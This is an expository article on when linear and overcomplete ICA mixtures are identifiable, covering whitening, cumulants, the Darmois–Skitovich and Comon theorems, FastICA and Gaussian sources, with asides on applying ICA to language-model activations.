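# Independent component analysis: when linear and overcomplete mixtures can be identified

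## What is independent component analysis, and what does it mean to identify a mixture?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for splitting observed data into hidden signals that are statistically independent of one another. ICA models each observed quantity as a weighted sum of the hidden signals. Both the weights and the signals are unknown and must be estimated from the observations alone. Engineers use ICA to separate voices in recordings and to analyse measurements of brain activity, and more recently researchers have tried it on the inner workings of language models.

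The usual example, with which Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, begin, has two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. At any instant the microphones record

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the two speech signals and the four weights depend on how far each microphone stands from each speaker. (A real room adds delays and echoes, which this model leaves out.) Anyone who knew the weights could solve two equations for two unknowns. In practice nobody knows them, and the surprise of ICA is that the statistics of the recordings can make up for that.

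The model is x = As, where x is the observed vector with n coordinates, s is the vector of m sources, and A is the n-by-m mixing matrix. Equivalently, x = a₁s₁ + … + aₘsₘ, where aᵢ, the i-th column of A, is the direction along which source sᵢ enters the observations. In the simplest case, m equals n and A has an inverse. When m is greater than n, the model is overcomplete. The sources are independent, meaning that their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities, so knowing the value of one gives no information about the others.

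The method works well on speech, at least when the mixing is linear. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) reports a test on three short clips of real speech at a time. With linear mixing, FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, scored 0.97 to 0.99 on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.72 to 0.74 under the strongest nonlinear mixing tested.

The same equation may also describe a neural network's activation, the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input position. Many researchers suppose that a network represents a feature, some property of the input, as a direction in the space of activations. If an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present, then it has the form As, with the feature directions as the columns of A. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, add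 a statistical reason for using this model: a direction that people can interpret usually responds to a small selection of words or contexts, so the values along it should look less like a bell curve than the values along a random direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) questions whether the assumptions hold, because the features may outnumber the dimensions (the hypothesis of superposition) and may not be independent.

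### Identifiability, estimation and computation

Identifiability, as Forré (2026) describes it in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, is the question of how much of the mixing matrix A and the source distributions the distribution of x alone determines. The distribution of x is assumed to be known exactly, with no sampling error. The matrix A is identifiable if every matrix B for which Br has the same distribution as As, for some set of independent sources r, equals A apart from the order and scale of its columns. Finding one such B that differs from A in any other way is enough to show that the mixture is not identifiable. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, use a definition of this kind but limit how many sources r may contain and how many of them may be Gaussian. The definition covers only A, and when there are more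 sources than observations, it may be impossible to work out the sources even if A is known perfectly.

Hyvärinen and Oja give an example with two independent sources, each uniform on an interval around zero, and a mixing matrix with columns (2, 2) and (3, 1). Plotted against each other, the sources fill a square, and the mixtures fill a parallelogram whose edges run parallel to (2, 2) and (3, 1). So the distribution of x determines the columns, and one could read them off the parallelogram's edges.

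This method is poor in practice, though, because it works only for uniform sources and forty data points do not show clear edges. How close we can get to A with N observations is a question of estimation, and a mixture can be identifiable even if estimating A would take far more data than anyone has.

Computation is a separate difficulty again: the information may be in the data and an algorithm may still fail to extract it in reasonable time. Liu and Han ran FastICA on a million activations from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A plain run met their convergence criterion on 2 layers. After they rescaled every activation to unit length and allowed a small share of the components to remain unsettled, they could accept 10. The activations were the same ones throughout, so the 8 extra layers reflect better numerical practice and have no bearing on identifiability.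 (Nor does convergence show that the model x = As is true of GPT-2. An algorithm of this sort will return directions for data that no independent sources produced.)

### Why order and scale are always lost

Even in the best case some of A is out of reach. Double the first column of A and halve the first source, and x does not change. Swap two columns along with their sources, and x does not change either. In matrix form, let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders coordinates, and D an invertible diagonal matrix, which rescales them. Then

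As = (APD)(D⁻¹Pᵀs).

The right-hand side is again a mixing matrix times a vector of sources. These sources are still independent, because reordering them and rescaling each one separately cannot make them dependent. Both descriptions produce the same x, so we cannot tell from observations of x which one is correct.

The ambiguity in the scale and order of the sources does little harm. A loud speaker far from the microphones and a quiet one close by are equivalent in the model, and few applications depend on which voice comes out first. By convention, every source has a variance of one, which fixes the scale up to sign. The sign can matter when people interpret the output. For example, Liu and Han look at the inputs at both the positive and negative ends of a component where needed. A constant shift of the sources is also undetectable if the model allows an offset, so people usually subtract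 the mean from the data first and assume that all sources have mean zero.

### What covariance leaves open

The obvious statistic to try first is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of observed coordinates varies together. For sources of unit variance the covariance of x is AAᵀ. Now let Q be any orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Because QQᵀ is the identity,

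(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ,

and the mixing matrix AQ gives the same covariance as A. With the columns (2, 2) and (3, 1) from before, the variances are 13 and 5 and the covariance is 7. Rotate by 45 degrees and the columns become (5, 3)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. These point in quite different directions, yet the variances are still 13 and 5 and the covariance is still 7.

Whitening shows how much of the mixing matrix A the covariance leaves undetermined. This linear change of coordinates gives the data identity covariance by projecting them onto the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and dividing each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. The whitened data still follow the model, with a new mixing matrix whose product with its own transpose is the identity. The new matrix is therefore orthogonal, and only a rotation remains unknown. A square A has n² entries, and whitening leaves n(n−1)/2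 free parameters, which is a single angle when n = 2 and 4,950 parameters out of 10,000 when n = 100. Hyvärinen and Oja reasonably say that whitening solves half of the problem.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the older and more familiar method, also works from the covariance matrix. It picks the orthogonal axes along which the data vary most, but the sources need not lie along them. PCA returns components that are uncorrelated, which is a weaker property than independence.

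Being uncorrelated is a much weaker condition than being independent, as an example with two fair coins shows. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each +1 or −1, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees to get y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Both have variance one and their covariance is zero, so covariance cannot distinguish the rotated pair from the original. But y₁ and y₂ are strongly dependent, because y₂ is zero whenever the coins agree and y₁ is zero whenever they differ. Statistics beyond the covariance can detect this dependence. For example, the average of y₁²y₂² is 0, but independence would require it to be 1.

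So for coins the leftover rotation is visible, if one knows where to look. For Gaussian sources it is not. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians is

(1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Every rotation of the pair has the same density, and its coordinates are again independent. The same holds in any number of dimensions, so As and AQs have the same distribution for every rotation Q. The two mixing matrices in the numerical example, which shared a covariance matrix, now share everything. More data would not help, and neither would a better algorithm.

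This explains why ICA needs an assumption about the shape of the source distributions as well as independence. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) starts by assuming only that the mixing is linear, in which case any invertible matrix could relate the true sources to the recovered ones. Its version of ICA narrows the possibilities by requiring independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian.

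### How the idea arose

Hyvärinen and Oja suspect that the Gaussian case is also the main reason ICA took so long to catch on, since most of classical statistics assumed Gaussian data. Jutten (2024), in *Separation of sources*, traces the work to 1982, when he, Jeanny Hérault and Bernard Ans were talking with neuroscientists about two kinds of nerve fibre that report on a moving joint. Each fibre carries a mixture of the joint's position and its speed, and they wanted to know how the brain could separate the two. Jutten treats position and speed as independent because, at any single instant, knowing one gives no information about the other, even though speed is the derivative of position. Their 1985 algorithm adjusted the unmixing weights until nonlinear functions of the outputs were uncorrelated, but it came with no proof of identifiability or convergence. It assumed only independence, which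 Sejnowski, in *Preface to ICA*, points out is not sufficient without constraints on the source distributions. Pierre Comon supplied the theory in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994), which defines ICA as the search for a linear transformation that makes the components as statistically independent as possible, and contrasts it with PCA, which can impose independence only up to second order. Comon's identifiability theorem depends on a result that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved in 1953 and 1954, which singles out the Gaussian among all distributions using independent linear combinations. Harald Cramér (1936) and Józef Marcinkiewicz (1939) had earlier proved other theorems that single out the Gaussian. According to Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, the field stayed small until the mid-1990s, when faster algorithms brought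 it wider attention.

### Characteristic functions and cumulants

Those older theorems use a tool that does for the whole distribution what the covariance matrix does for its second-order part. The characteristic function of a random vector x is

φ(t) = E[exp(i t·x)],

where E is the expectation and t is a vector with n coordinates. The exponential always has absolute value one, so the expectation exists for every distribution, however heavy its tails. Two vectors with the same characteristic function at every t have the same distribution. For a sum of independent variables the characteristic functions multiply, so their logarithms add (wherever the logarithm makes sense, which always includes a region around t = 0). Applied to x = As, this gives

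log φₓ(t) = log φ₁(a₁·t) + … + log φₘ(aₘ·t),

with φⱼ the characteristic function of source j. Each source contributes one term, and each term depends on t only through the direction of that source's column.

Cumulants are the coefficients that appear when one expands this logarithm around zero. For a single variable s,

log φ(t) = κ₁(it) + κ₂(it)²/2! + κ₃(it)³/3! + κ₄(it)⁴/4! + …

as far as the moments of s exist. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. For a variable with mean zero the third is E[s³], and the fourth is E[s⁴] − 3(E[s²])². Two rules make cumulants useful:

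- If s₁ and s₂ are independent, κᵣ(s₁ + s₂) = κᵣ(s₁) + κᵣ(s₂).
- For any constant c, κᵣ(cs) = cʳκᵣ(s).

The first property holds because the logarithms add. The second holds because the characteristic function of cs at t is that of s at ct, so the r-th coefficient is multiplied by cʳ. Ordinary moments do not add in this way. The average fourth power of a sum of two independent zero-mean variables contains a cross term, 6E[s₁²]E[s₂²], which the −3(E[s²])² term in the fourth cumulant cancels.

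For a Gaussian, log φ(t) is a quadratic polynomial in t, so every cumulant beyond the second is zero. Forré shows the converse, that a variable whose cumulants are all zero from the third onwards must be Gaussian. Apart from the Gaussian (and constants, its limiting case), any distribution with moments of every order has infinitely many non-zero cumulants.

Dividing the fourth cumulant by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, which allows shapes to be compared regardless of scale and is zero for a Gaussian. For a variable that equals +a or −a with probability p each and is otherwise zero, Forré calculates an excess kurtosis of (1 − 6p)/(2p). With p = 0.01, the variable is non-zero two per cent of the time and its excess kurtosis is 47. Variables with positive excess kurtosis are called super-Gaussian, and sparse variables like this one are typical examples. With p = 1/2, the variable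 is a fair coin and its excess kurtosis is −2. With p = 1/6, the excess kurtosis is exactly zero, although a variable with three possible values is not Gaussian. Non-zero excess kurtosis is therefore enough to show that a source is non-Gaussian, but some non-Gaussian sources have zero excess kurtosis.

Kurtosis is also awkward to estimate, because fourth powers magnify outliers. In a sample of 1,000 values with variance one, a single value of 10 adds 10 to the average fourth power, whose expected value for a Gaussian is only 3. And cumulants in general describe log φ at the origin, which need not fix the distribution. Forré gives a classical pair of distributions, one with a smooth density and one concentrated on isolated points, whose characteristic functions agree for all t between −1 and 1 and differ beyond. (Neither has a finite mean. With sufficiently light tails, agreement near the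 origin does imply agreement everywhere.)

For the two coins, the rules are enough to find the missing angle. The combination y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every θ, so covariance could not determine the angle. Its fourth cumulant is −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which equals −2 when y is one of the coins and rises to −1 at 45 degrees, where y mixes the coins equally.

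## Why can non-Gaussian sources be recovered from as many observations?

The fourth cumulant finds the angle for two coins, but coins are an unusually simple case. Darmois and Skitovich, working separately, proved that no pair of independent non-Gaussian sources stays independent after a rotation that mixes them. If such a pair existed, we could not use the data to distinguish the original sources from the rotated ones, and ICA would fail for that pair just as it fails for Gaussians.

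### The Darmois–Skitovich theorem

Let s₁, …, sₘ be independent random variables, none of them constant, and form two linear combinations of them:

y₁ = λ₁s₁ + … + λₘsₘ
y₂ = μ₁s₁ + … + μₘsₘ

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, then every sⱼ for which λⱼ and μⱼ are both non-zero is Gaussian.

A variable that enters only one of the two combinations can have any distribution. The theorem also requires no assumptions about densities, variances or even means. Gaussians satisfy the condition for suitable coefficients. For example, the sum and the difference of two independent standard Gaussians are independent.

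Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, set out the proof in stages, and Forré uses the same tools to prove a more general result. It begins with logarithms. Write ψⱼ for the logarithm of the characteristic function of sⱼ. Because the sources are independent, the logarithm of the joint characteristic function of y₁ and y₂ at the point (u, v) is the sum of the terms ψⱼ(λⱼu + μⱼv). Because y₁ and y₂ are independent, it is also a function of u plus a function of v. Any source that enters only one combination contributes a term in u alone or in v alone, so we can move it to the right-hand side. For the p sources that enter both, this leaves

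Σ ψⱼ(λⱼu + μⱼv) = f(u) + g(v)

for all u and v near zero. Most functions cannot satisfy an equation like this, since the left side mixes u and v and the right side keeps them apart.

Suppose for now that the ratios λⱼ/μⱼ are all different. To isolate ψ₁, we shift (u, v) by a small step (h, k) and subtract the original equation from the shifted one. If we choose the step so that λ₂h + μ₂k = 0, the argument of ψ₂ does not change, so its term cancels. The argument of ψ₁ does change, because its ratio is different, which leaves the difference between the values of ψ₁ at two nearby points. The right-hand side is still a function of u plus a function of v. Doing this once for each source other than s₁, p − 1 times in all, removes the terms of those sources. Another shift, in u alone, removes the function of v, and a final shift, in v alone, removes the function of u. So p + 1 successive differences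 reduce ψ₁ to zero.

Polynomials of degree p have this property, since each difference lowers the degree by one. They are the only continuous functions that do, provided the differences vanish for all small step sizes. A single step size would not be enough because, as Forré points out, sin(2πu) does not change when u moves by 1. Forré averages the equation over the step sizes, which expresses ψ₁ in terms of its own local averages. The average of a continuous function is differentiable, so ψ₁ is differentiable. Repeating this argument gives derivatives up to order p + 1. Differentiating the original equation once in each step size shows that the derivative of order p + 1 is zero, so ψ₁ is a polynomial of degree at most p near the origin.

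Marcinkiewicz's theorem now caps the degree at two. If a characteristic function equals the exponential of a polynomial near zero, the polynomial has degree at most two and the variable is Gaussian or constant. The reason becomes visible when t takes complex values, which is legitimate here because such a characteristic function extends to the whole complex plane. At t = a + ib,

|φ(a + ib)| ≤ E[exp(−bs)] = φ(ib),

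since exp(ias) has absolute value one. On every horizontal line, therefore, |φ| is largest where the line crosses the imaginary axis, a fact that Forré calls the ridge property. Now suppose that log φ is a polynomial of degree d. Far from zero, |φ| grows fastest along d equally spaced directions. Take a distant point in one of these directions that is off the imaginary axis. The point on the axis at the same height is nearer to zero, so |φ| is smaller there, which contradicts the ridge property. All d directions must then lie on the imaginary axis, and the axis has only two ends.

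The remaining case is when two ratios coincide, say λ₁/μ₁ = λ₂/μ₂. No shift can then remove ψ₂ and keep ψ₁. But the two sources enter y₁ and y₂ only through λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ and a multiple of it, so we can treat that sum as one source. The argument above shows that it is Gaussian. By Cramér's decomposition theorem, independent variables whose sum is Gaussian are each Gaussian (or constant), so s₁ and s₂ are too. This is consistent with the central limit theorem, by which sums of many non-Gaussian variables approach a Gaussian. As Pavan and Miranda explain, a finite sum of non-Gaussian variables can come close to a Gaussian without ever being one.

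This result depends mainly on Marcinkiewicz's and Cramér's theorems. *Cumulants in noncommutative probability II. Generalized Gaussian random variables* proves that the two together imply the Darmois–Skitovich theorem in a much wider algebraic setting. In free probability, where random variables need not commute, the analogue of Darmois–Skitovich fails for three or more variables, so the analogue of at least one of Marcinkiewicz's and Cramér's theorems must fail too.

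If y₁ and y₂ have exactly one source in common (p = 1), its ψ is a polynomial of degree at most one, so the source is constant. Two independent combinations of non-constant sources therefore cannot share exactly one source.

### Comon's theorem

Comon turned this into the basic identifiability result for ICA in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* Let x = As, where A is square and invertible and the sources s are independent and not constant. Then A is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

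To derive it, suppose that As and Br have the same distribution, where B is also invertible and r is another vector of independent sources. We fix the scale by giving all the sources unit variance. Then r has the same distribution as Ms, with M = B⁻¹A. The covariance of r is the identity and the covariance of Ms is MMᵀ, so M is orthogonal. This is the rotation that whitening does not determine, and we still have to show that M can only reorder the sources and flip their signs.

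If the j-th column of M has non-zero entries in two different rows, then sⱼ enters two of the components of Ms. Those components are independent, so sⱼ is Gaussian by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. The column for each non-Gaussian source therefore has a single non-zero entry, which must be +1 or −1 because the columns of an orthogonal matrix have length one.

If no source is Gaussian, the argument is already complete. If one is, the other n − 1 columns of M each have their single non-zero entry in a different row. The last column must be orthogonal to all of them, so it can be non-zero only in the remaining row. The other sources therefore fix the direction of the Gaussian one. In both cases, A = BM has the same columns as B up to order and sign. With two Gaussian sources, rotating that pair alone gives a second solution, so the theorem allows at most one.

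The result also holds for sources without variances, although the derivation used them. Cauchy sources have neither a mean nor a variance, so the observations cannot be whitened. We then know only that M is invertible, but the rest of the argument still holds. If the Gaussian source's column had non-zero entries in two rows, those two components of Ms would share only that source, which the case p = 1 excludes. Forré's version of the theorem covers sources without variances. It also requires only one of the two descriptions, As or Br, to have at most one Gaussian source, because both have the same number of Gaussian sources.

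Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*, found a more direct route. Its idea is easiest to see for sources with smooth, positive densities. The logarithm of a joint density of independent variables is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. Write dⱼ(sⱼ) for the diagonal entries. Rotating the sources by M turns the off-diagonal entry in row k and column l into

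Σ MₖⱼMₗⱼ dⱼ(sⱼ),

with the sum running over j. If the rotated variables are independent as well, this has to be zero for all values of the sources. Each term depends on a different source, so each must be constant. Whenever Mₖⱼ and Mₗⱼ are both non-zero, dⱼ is then constant, the log density of sⱼ is a quadratic, and sⱼ is Gaussian. This is much shorter than the proof by characteristic functions. In this simple form it does not cover the coins, though, which have no density.

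The theorem also justifies looking for a matrix W that makes the components of Wx independent, because any such W recovers the sources up to order and scale. Pavan and Miranda add that the components of Wx only need to be independent in pairs, since the proof compares two of them at a time. The true sources must still be jointly independent.

### Two uniform sources, rotated

The theorem guarantees that a rotated pair of non-Gaussian sources is dependent. How large is the dependence, and where does it show up? Take two independent sources, each uniform between −√3 and √3, so that the variance is one. The average fourth power is 9/5, which makes the excess kurtosis 1.8 − 3 = −1.2. Rotate by 45 degrees, as with the coins:

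y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2
y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The outputs have unit variance and covariance (1 − 1)/2 = 0. By the rules for cumulants, each has excess kurtosis (1/4)(−1.2) + (1/4)(−1.2) = −0.6, half that of the sources, so both outputs are closer to Gaussian than the sources.

The dependence shows up in a joint cumulant. For variables with mean zero,

cum(y₁, y₁, y₂, y₂) = E[y₁²y₂²] − E[y₁²]E[y₂²] − 2(E[y₁y₂])²,

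and for independent variables this is zero. Here y₁²y₂² = (s₁² − s₂²)²/4, whose average is (1.8 + 1.8 − 2)/4 = 0.4. Independence would require an average of 1, so the cross-cumulant is 0.4 − 1 − 0 = −0.6. The negative sign makes sense geometrically. The rotated square stands on a corner, and when y₁ takes its largest value, √6, both sources are at their maximum and y₂ has to be zero. Large values of one output go with small values of the other.

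The general formula that Wang and Seigal use gives the same number more quickly, and for any rotation. Each source contributes its own fourth cumulant times the product of four coefficients, so the cross-cumulant is the sum of κ₄(sⱼ)λⱼ²μⱼ², with λⱼ and μⱼ the coefficients of sⱼ in y₁ and y₂. For a rotation by θ, with y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ and y₂ = s₁ sin θ − s₂ cos θ, the values are:

| Sources | Angle | Covariance | Excess kurtosis of y₁ and of y₂ | cum(y₁, y₁, y₂, y₂) | cum(y₁, y₁, y₁, y₂) |
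|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 22.5° | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Uniform | 45° | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Gaussian | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Gaussian sources, E[y₁²y₂²] equals 1 at every angle. For the uniform sources, one cross-cumulant is zero at 45 degrees because the two sources' contributions cancel, so a single zero cross-cumulant does not prove independence.

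In the uniform rows, the excess kurtosis of y₁ plus that of y₂ plus twice cum(y₁, y₁, y₂, y₂) is −2.4 at every angle. Rotation only shifts this total between the outputs' own kurtosis and the cross-cumulant. For these two sources, making the outputs as non-Gaussian as possible is therefore the same as removing the dependence measured by the cross-cumulant.

### Maximising non-Gaussianity

That suggests searching for a source by finding the least Gaussian projection of the data, without first testing anything for independence. Hyvärinen and Oja motivate this with the central limit theorem, since a sum of two independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than either variable alone. There are exceptions. A mixture of a fair coin flip and a source with zero excess kurtosis has nonzero excess kurtosis, so by that measure it is less Gaussian than the source.

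Whitening the data makes the mixing matrix orthogonal, so for any unit vector w, the projection w·x equals z₁s₁ + … + zₙsₙ for some unit vector z. The excess kurtosis of this projection is the sum of zⱼ⁴κ₄(sⱼ). The squares zⱼ² add up to one, so the fourth powers add up to less than one unless a single zⱼ is ±1 and the rest are zero. As Forré shows, the absolute kurtosis of a projection therefore never exceeds the largest absolute kurtosis among the sources, and equals it only when the projection is a source, up to sign. Every other source with non-zero kurtosis is a local maximum of the absolute kurtosis. Once one source is found, the search continues among directions orthogonal to it.

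Entropy gives a measure of non-Gaussianity with no such dependence on one particular cumulant. Among all variables with a given variance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy. The amount by which a variable's entropy falls short of the Gaussian's is its negentropy, and this is zero only for a Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja show that for uncorrelated outputs of unit variance,

mutual information = constant − sum of the negentropies.

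Mutual information measures all dependence among the outputs and is zero only when they are independent. So maximising the total negentropy is the same as minimising the dependence. But negentropy depends on the whole density, which is hard to estimate from samples.

FastICA, the algorithm of Hyvärinen and Oja, therefore uses a stand-in. It chooses a function G and looks for unit vectors w that maximise

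(E[G(w·x)] − E[G(ν)])²,

where ν is a standard Gaussian. Taking G(u) = u⁴ gives back squared kurtosis. A common alternative is G(u) = log cosh u, which looks like a parabola near zero and like a straight line far away. Recall the sample of 1,000 values in which a single value of 10 adds 10 to the average fourth power. The same value adds about 0.009 to the average of log cosh, which for a Gaussian is about 0.37. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed that almost any error function can serve as a basis for a contrast, the quantity that an ICA algorithm optimises, which leaves users free to choose one that tolerates outliers.

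With g for the derivative of G and g′ for the derivative of g, one step of FastICA replaces w by

w⁺ = E[x g(w·x)] − E[g′(w·x)] w

and then rescales w⁺ to length one. The step repeats until the direction stops changing. It comes from Newton's method. At a maximum on the unit sphere, E[x g(w·x)] has to be a multiple of w, and Newton's method solves that equation by inverting a matrix of derivatives. Hyvärinen and Oja approximate the awkward part of this matrix, E[xxᵀg′(w·x)], by E[xxᵀ]E[g′(w·x)]. For whitened data that is a multiple of the identity, so there is no matrix left to invert, and no step size to tune either.

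For kurtosis we can see exactly what the step does. Take G(u) = u⁴/4, so that g(u) = u³ and the step becomes w⁺ = E[x(w·x)³] − 3w. Rewritten in terms of the sources, with z as before, this is

zⱼ⁺ = κ₄(sⱼ) zⱼ³.

Each FastICA step cubes every source's weight and multiplies it by that source's kurtosis. In the uniform example the two kurtoses are equal, so each step cubes the ratio z₂/z₁. A poor first guess with z₂/z₁ = 0.8 is nearly 39 degrees away from s₁. Four steps reduce the ratio to 0.512, 0.134, 0.0024 and then about 0.00000001. Only a start at exactly 45 degrees stays where it is, and any deviation from it grows. Convergence this fast depends on the data following the ICA model and on knowing the expectations exactly. A finite sample gives only estimates of the expectations, so a step no longer cubes the weights exactly, and FastICA usually settles on a slightly wrong direction.

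FastICA can find several sources one at a time, each time subtracting from w its projections onto the directions already found. It can also update all the directions together and make them orthogonal after each step, which keeps errors in the sources found first from affecting later ones.

### Why zero kurtosis is not fatal

Kurtosis is convenient, but Comon's theorem places no condition on it. The three-valued source from earlier has zero excess kurtosis. At unit variance, it equals √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, and is otherwise zero. For two independent such sources, the excess kurtosis of every projection is zero, every fourth-order cross-cumulant is zero at every angle, and the FastICA step for kurtosis returns the zero vector. Their entries in the table above would be the same as those for the Gaussians.

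Still, they are not Gaussian, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem a rotated pair must be dependent. We can check this for a 45-degree rotation. The output y₁ equals √6 only when both sources equal √3, which has probability 1/36, and y₂ is then zero. Overall, y₂ is zero with probability 1/2. If the outputs were independent, the two events would occur together with probability 1/72, but they occur together with probability 1/36.

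Other statistics differ between the source and the mixture. The sixth cumulant is −6 for this source and −1.5 for the 45-degree mixture. The average of log cosh also differs, at 0.357 for the source, 0.371 for the mixture and 0.375 for a Gaussian, though these gaps are small and easy to miss in a modest sample.

The proof shows why some such statistic must exist. It uses the whole logarithm of the characteristic function, which is a polynomial only for Gaussian variables and constants. Kurtosis depends on only one coefficient of that logarithm's expansion, so a method based on kurtosis alone can't distinguish a source with zero kurtosis from a Gaussian one. It can recover one such source by elimination, but not two. Log cosh can also fail, because a non-Gaussian source may happen to have the same average of log cosh as a Gaussian. If FastICA fails with one choice of G, another may still succeed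 on the same data.

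## What can be recovered when some sources or the noise are Gaussian?

By Comon's theorem, the whole mixing matrix can be recovered only if at most one source is Gaussian, and real data often violate this condition. Several sources may be Gaussian, and measurement noise, which people usually model as Gaussian, tends to affect every observed coordinate. The non-Gaussian part of the mixture can still largely be recovered. The statisticians Abram Kagan, Yuri Linnik and C. R. Rao published the key theorem in a 1973 monograph, two decades before Comon's paper.

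### The splitting theorem

Let x = As, where the sources are independent and not constant and no two columns of A are collinear. (If two columns are a and 2a, with sources u and v, then only u + 2v reaches the observations, and we can treat that sum as one source.) Put the non-Gaussian sources into a vector s₁ and the Gaussian ones into a vector s₂, and split the columns of A to match:

x = A₁s₁ + A₂s₂.

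In the form Wang and Seigal use, the theorem is that the distribution of x determines A₁ up to the order and scale of its columns. This holds for any number of sources, Gaussian or not.

To see why, suppose that As and Br have the same distribution, where B has no collinear columns either and r is another vector of independent, non-constant sources. Near t = 0 the logarithms of the two characteristic functions agree:

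Σ ψⱼ(aⱼ·t) = Σ χₗ(bₗ·t),

with one ψ for each source in s and one χ for each source in r. Forré removes terms by taking differences, as in the proof of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Here a step in t perpendicular to a column removes that column's term. Now take a column b₁ of B and suppose that no column of A is collinear with it. For every other column, in either matrix, there is a step perpendicular to that column but not to b₁, so we can remove every term except χ₁. As before, χ₁ must then be a polynomial near the origin, and its source is Gaussian by Marcinkiewicz's theorem.

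A column of B with a non-Gaussian source must therefore be collinear with some column of A. The terms for these two columns both depend on aⱼ·t, so taking differences leaves both in place, and the argument shows only that one term minus the other is a polynomial. By Marcinkiewicz's theorem again, either both sources are Gaussian or neither is. Applying the same argument with A and B swapped then pairs the columns of A that have non-Gaussian sources with those of B. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem is the special case in which x has two coordinates and one of the matrices is the identity.

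The columns of A₂ have no such protection, because Gaussian sources can still be rotated. If two of them have equal variance and enter along columns b and c, then b + c and b − c explain the data just as well. Wang and Seigal give the corresponding formula for unequal variances. (With more sources than dimensions, the column of even a single Gaussian source can be ambiguous.)

### Several Gaussian sources in a square mixture

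When A is square and invertible and there is no noise, we can calculate exactly how much ambiguity Gaussian sources add. Let k of the n sources be Gaussian, and let all the sources have unit variance. As in the proof of Comon's theorem, any two solutions A and B differ by an orthogonal matrix M = B⁻¹A, and each non-Gaussian source's column of M has a single non-zero entry, +1 or −1. The other k columns must be orthogonal to these, so they can be non-zero only in the k remaining rows, where they form a k-by-k orthogonal matrix. If k is 1, that matrix is ±1 and the result is the same as Comon's theorem. If k is 2 or more, every k-by-k orthogonal matrix gives a valid solution, so the solutions have k(k−1)/2 free parameters.

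The subspace that the Gaussian columns span is still determined. The covariance of x is A₁A₁ᵀ + A₂A₂ᵀ. We know A₁A₁ᵀ because it does not depend on the order or signs of A₁'s columns. Subtracting it from the known covariance gives A₂A₂ᵀ, whose columns span the same subspace as those of A₂.

With one uniform source and two Gaussian ones, for example, the whitened data form a round cloud with two flat ends. The axis through the flat ends is the direction of the uniform source, and the plane perpendicular to it contains the directions of the Gaussian sources. Rotating the cloud about this axis leaves its distribution unchanged, so we can't determine the two Gaussian directions within that plane, however much data we have.

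An activation in GPT-2 Small has width n = 768. If 100 of the 768 sources are Gaussian, the distribution of x determines 668 directions and a 100-dimensional subspace, and leaves 4,950 parameters free inside that subspace. Whitening alone would leave 294,528 parameters free.

In *Beyond Comon's Identifiability Theorem for Independent Component Analysis*, Boscolo, Pan and Roychowdhury (2002) extended Comon's result to this case by proving that minimising mutual information, the usual ICA criterion, can always separate the non-Gaussian sources, however many Gaussian ones are mixed in. The same optimisation works when there is a single Gaussian source, so users do not have to decide beforehand which case applies.

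In practice, the number of non-Gaussian sources, k, is unknown. Virta, Nordhausen and Oja (2016), in *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components*, extract the sources one at a time, each time maximising a weighted sum of squared skewness (the third cumulant at unit variance) and squared excess kurtosis. Both are zero for a Gaussian, so each extraction also tests whether anything non-Gaussian remains. Using both cumulants allows the method to detect a skewed source with zero excess kurtosis. It would still count the symmetric three-valued source with zero excess kurtosis as noise, because that source also has zero skewness.

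A more common mistake is to discard dimensions by variance, as many users do when they run PCA first and apply ICA only to the leading components. Risk, Matteson and Ruppert (2015) point out in *Linear Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Maximum Likelihood* that this can remove a weak non-Gaussian source and keep strong Gaussian noise. They instead choose dimensions by how non-Gaussian the data are along them. On a brain-imaging dataset, their method found artefacts that PCA followed by ICA missed.

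### Stopping at the subspace

Some users only want to separate the non-Gaussian dimensions from the Gaussian ones. Non-Gaussian component analysis does this under a weaker assumption than ICA. *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017) models the data as a non-Gaussian vector in one subspace and an independent Gaussian vector in the orthogonal subspace. The coordinates of the non-Gaussian vector may depend on one another in any way.

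Even when the non-Gaussian subspace can be identified, individual directions inside it may not be. Suppose that the non-Gaussian part is a point chosen uniformly on a circle. Neither coordinate is Gaussian, so the plane of the circle can be distinguished from the Gaussian dimensions, but every pair of perpendicular axes in that plane describes the circle equally well. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Log-Density Gradient Estimation* (2016) credits Theis and Kawanabe (2006) with the proof that the subspace is identifiable.

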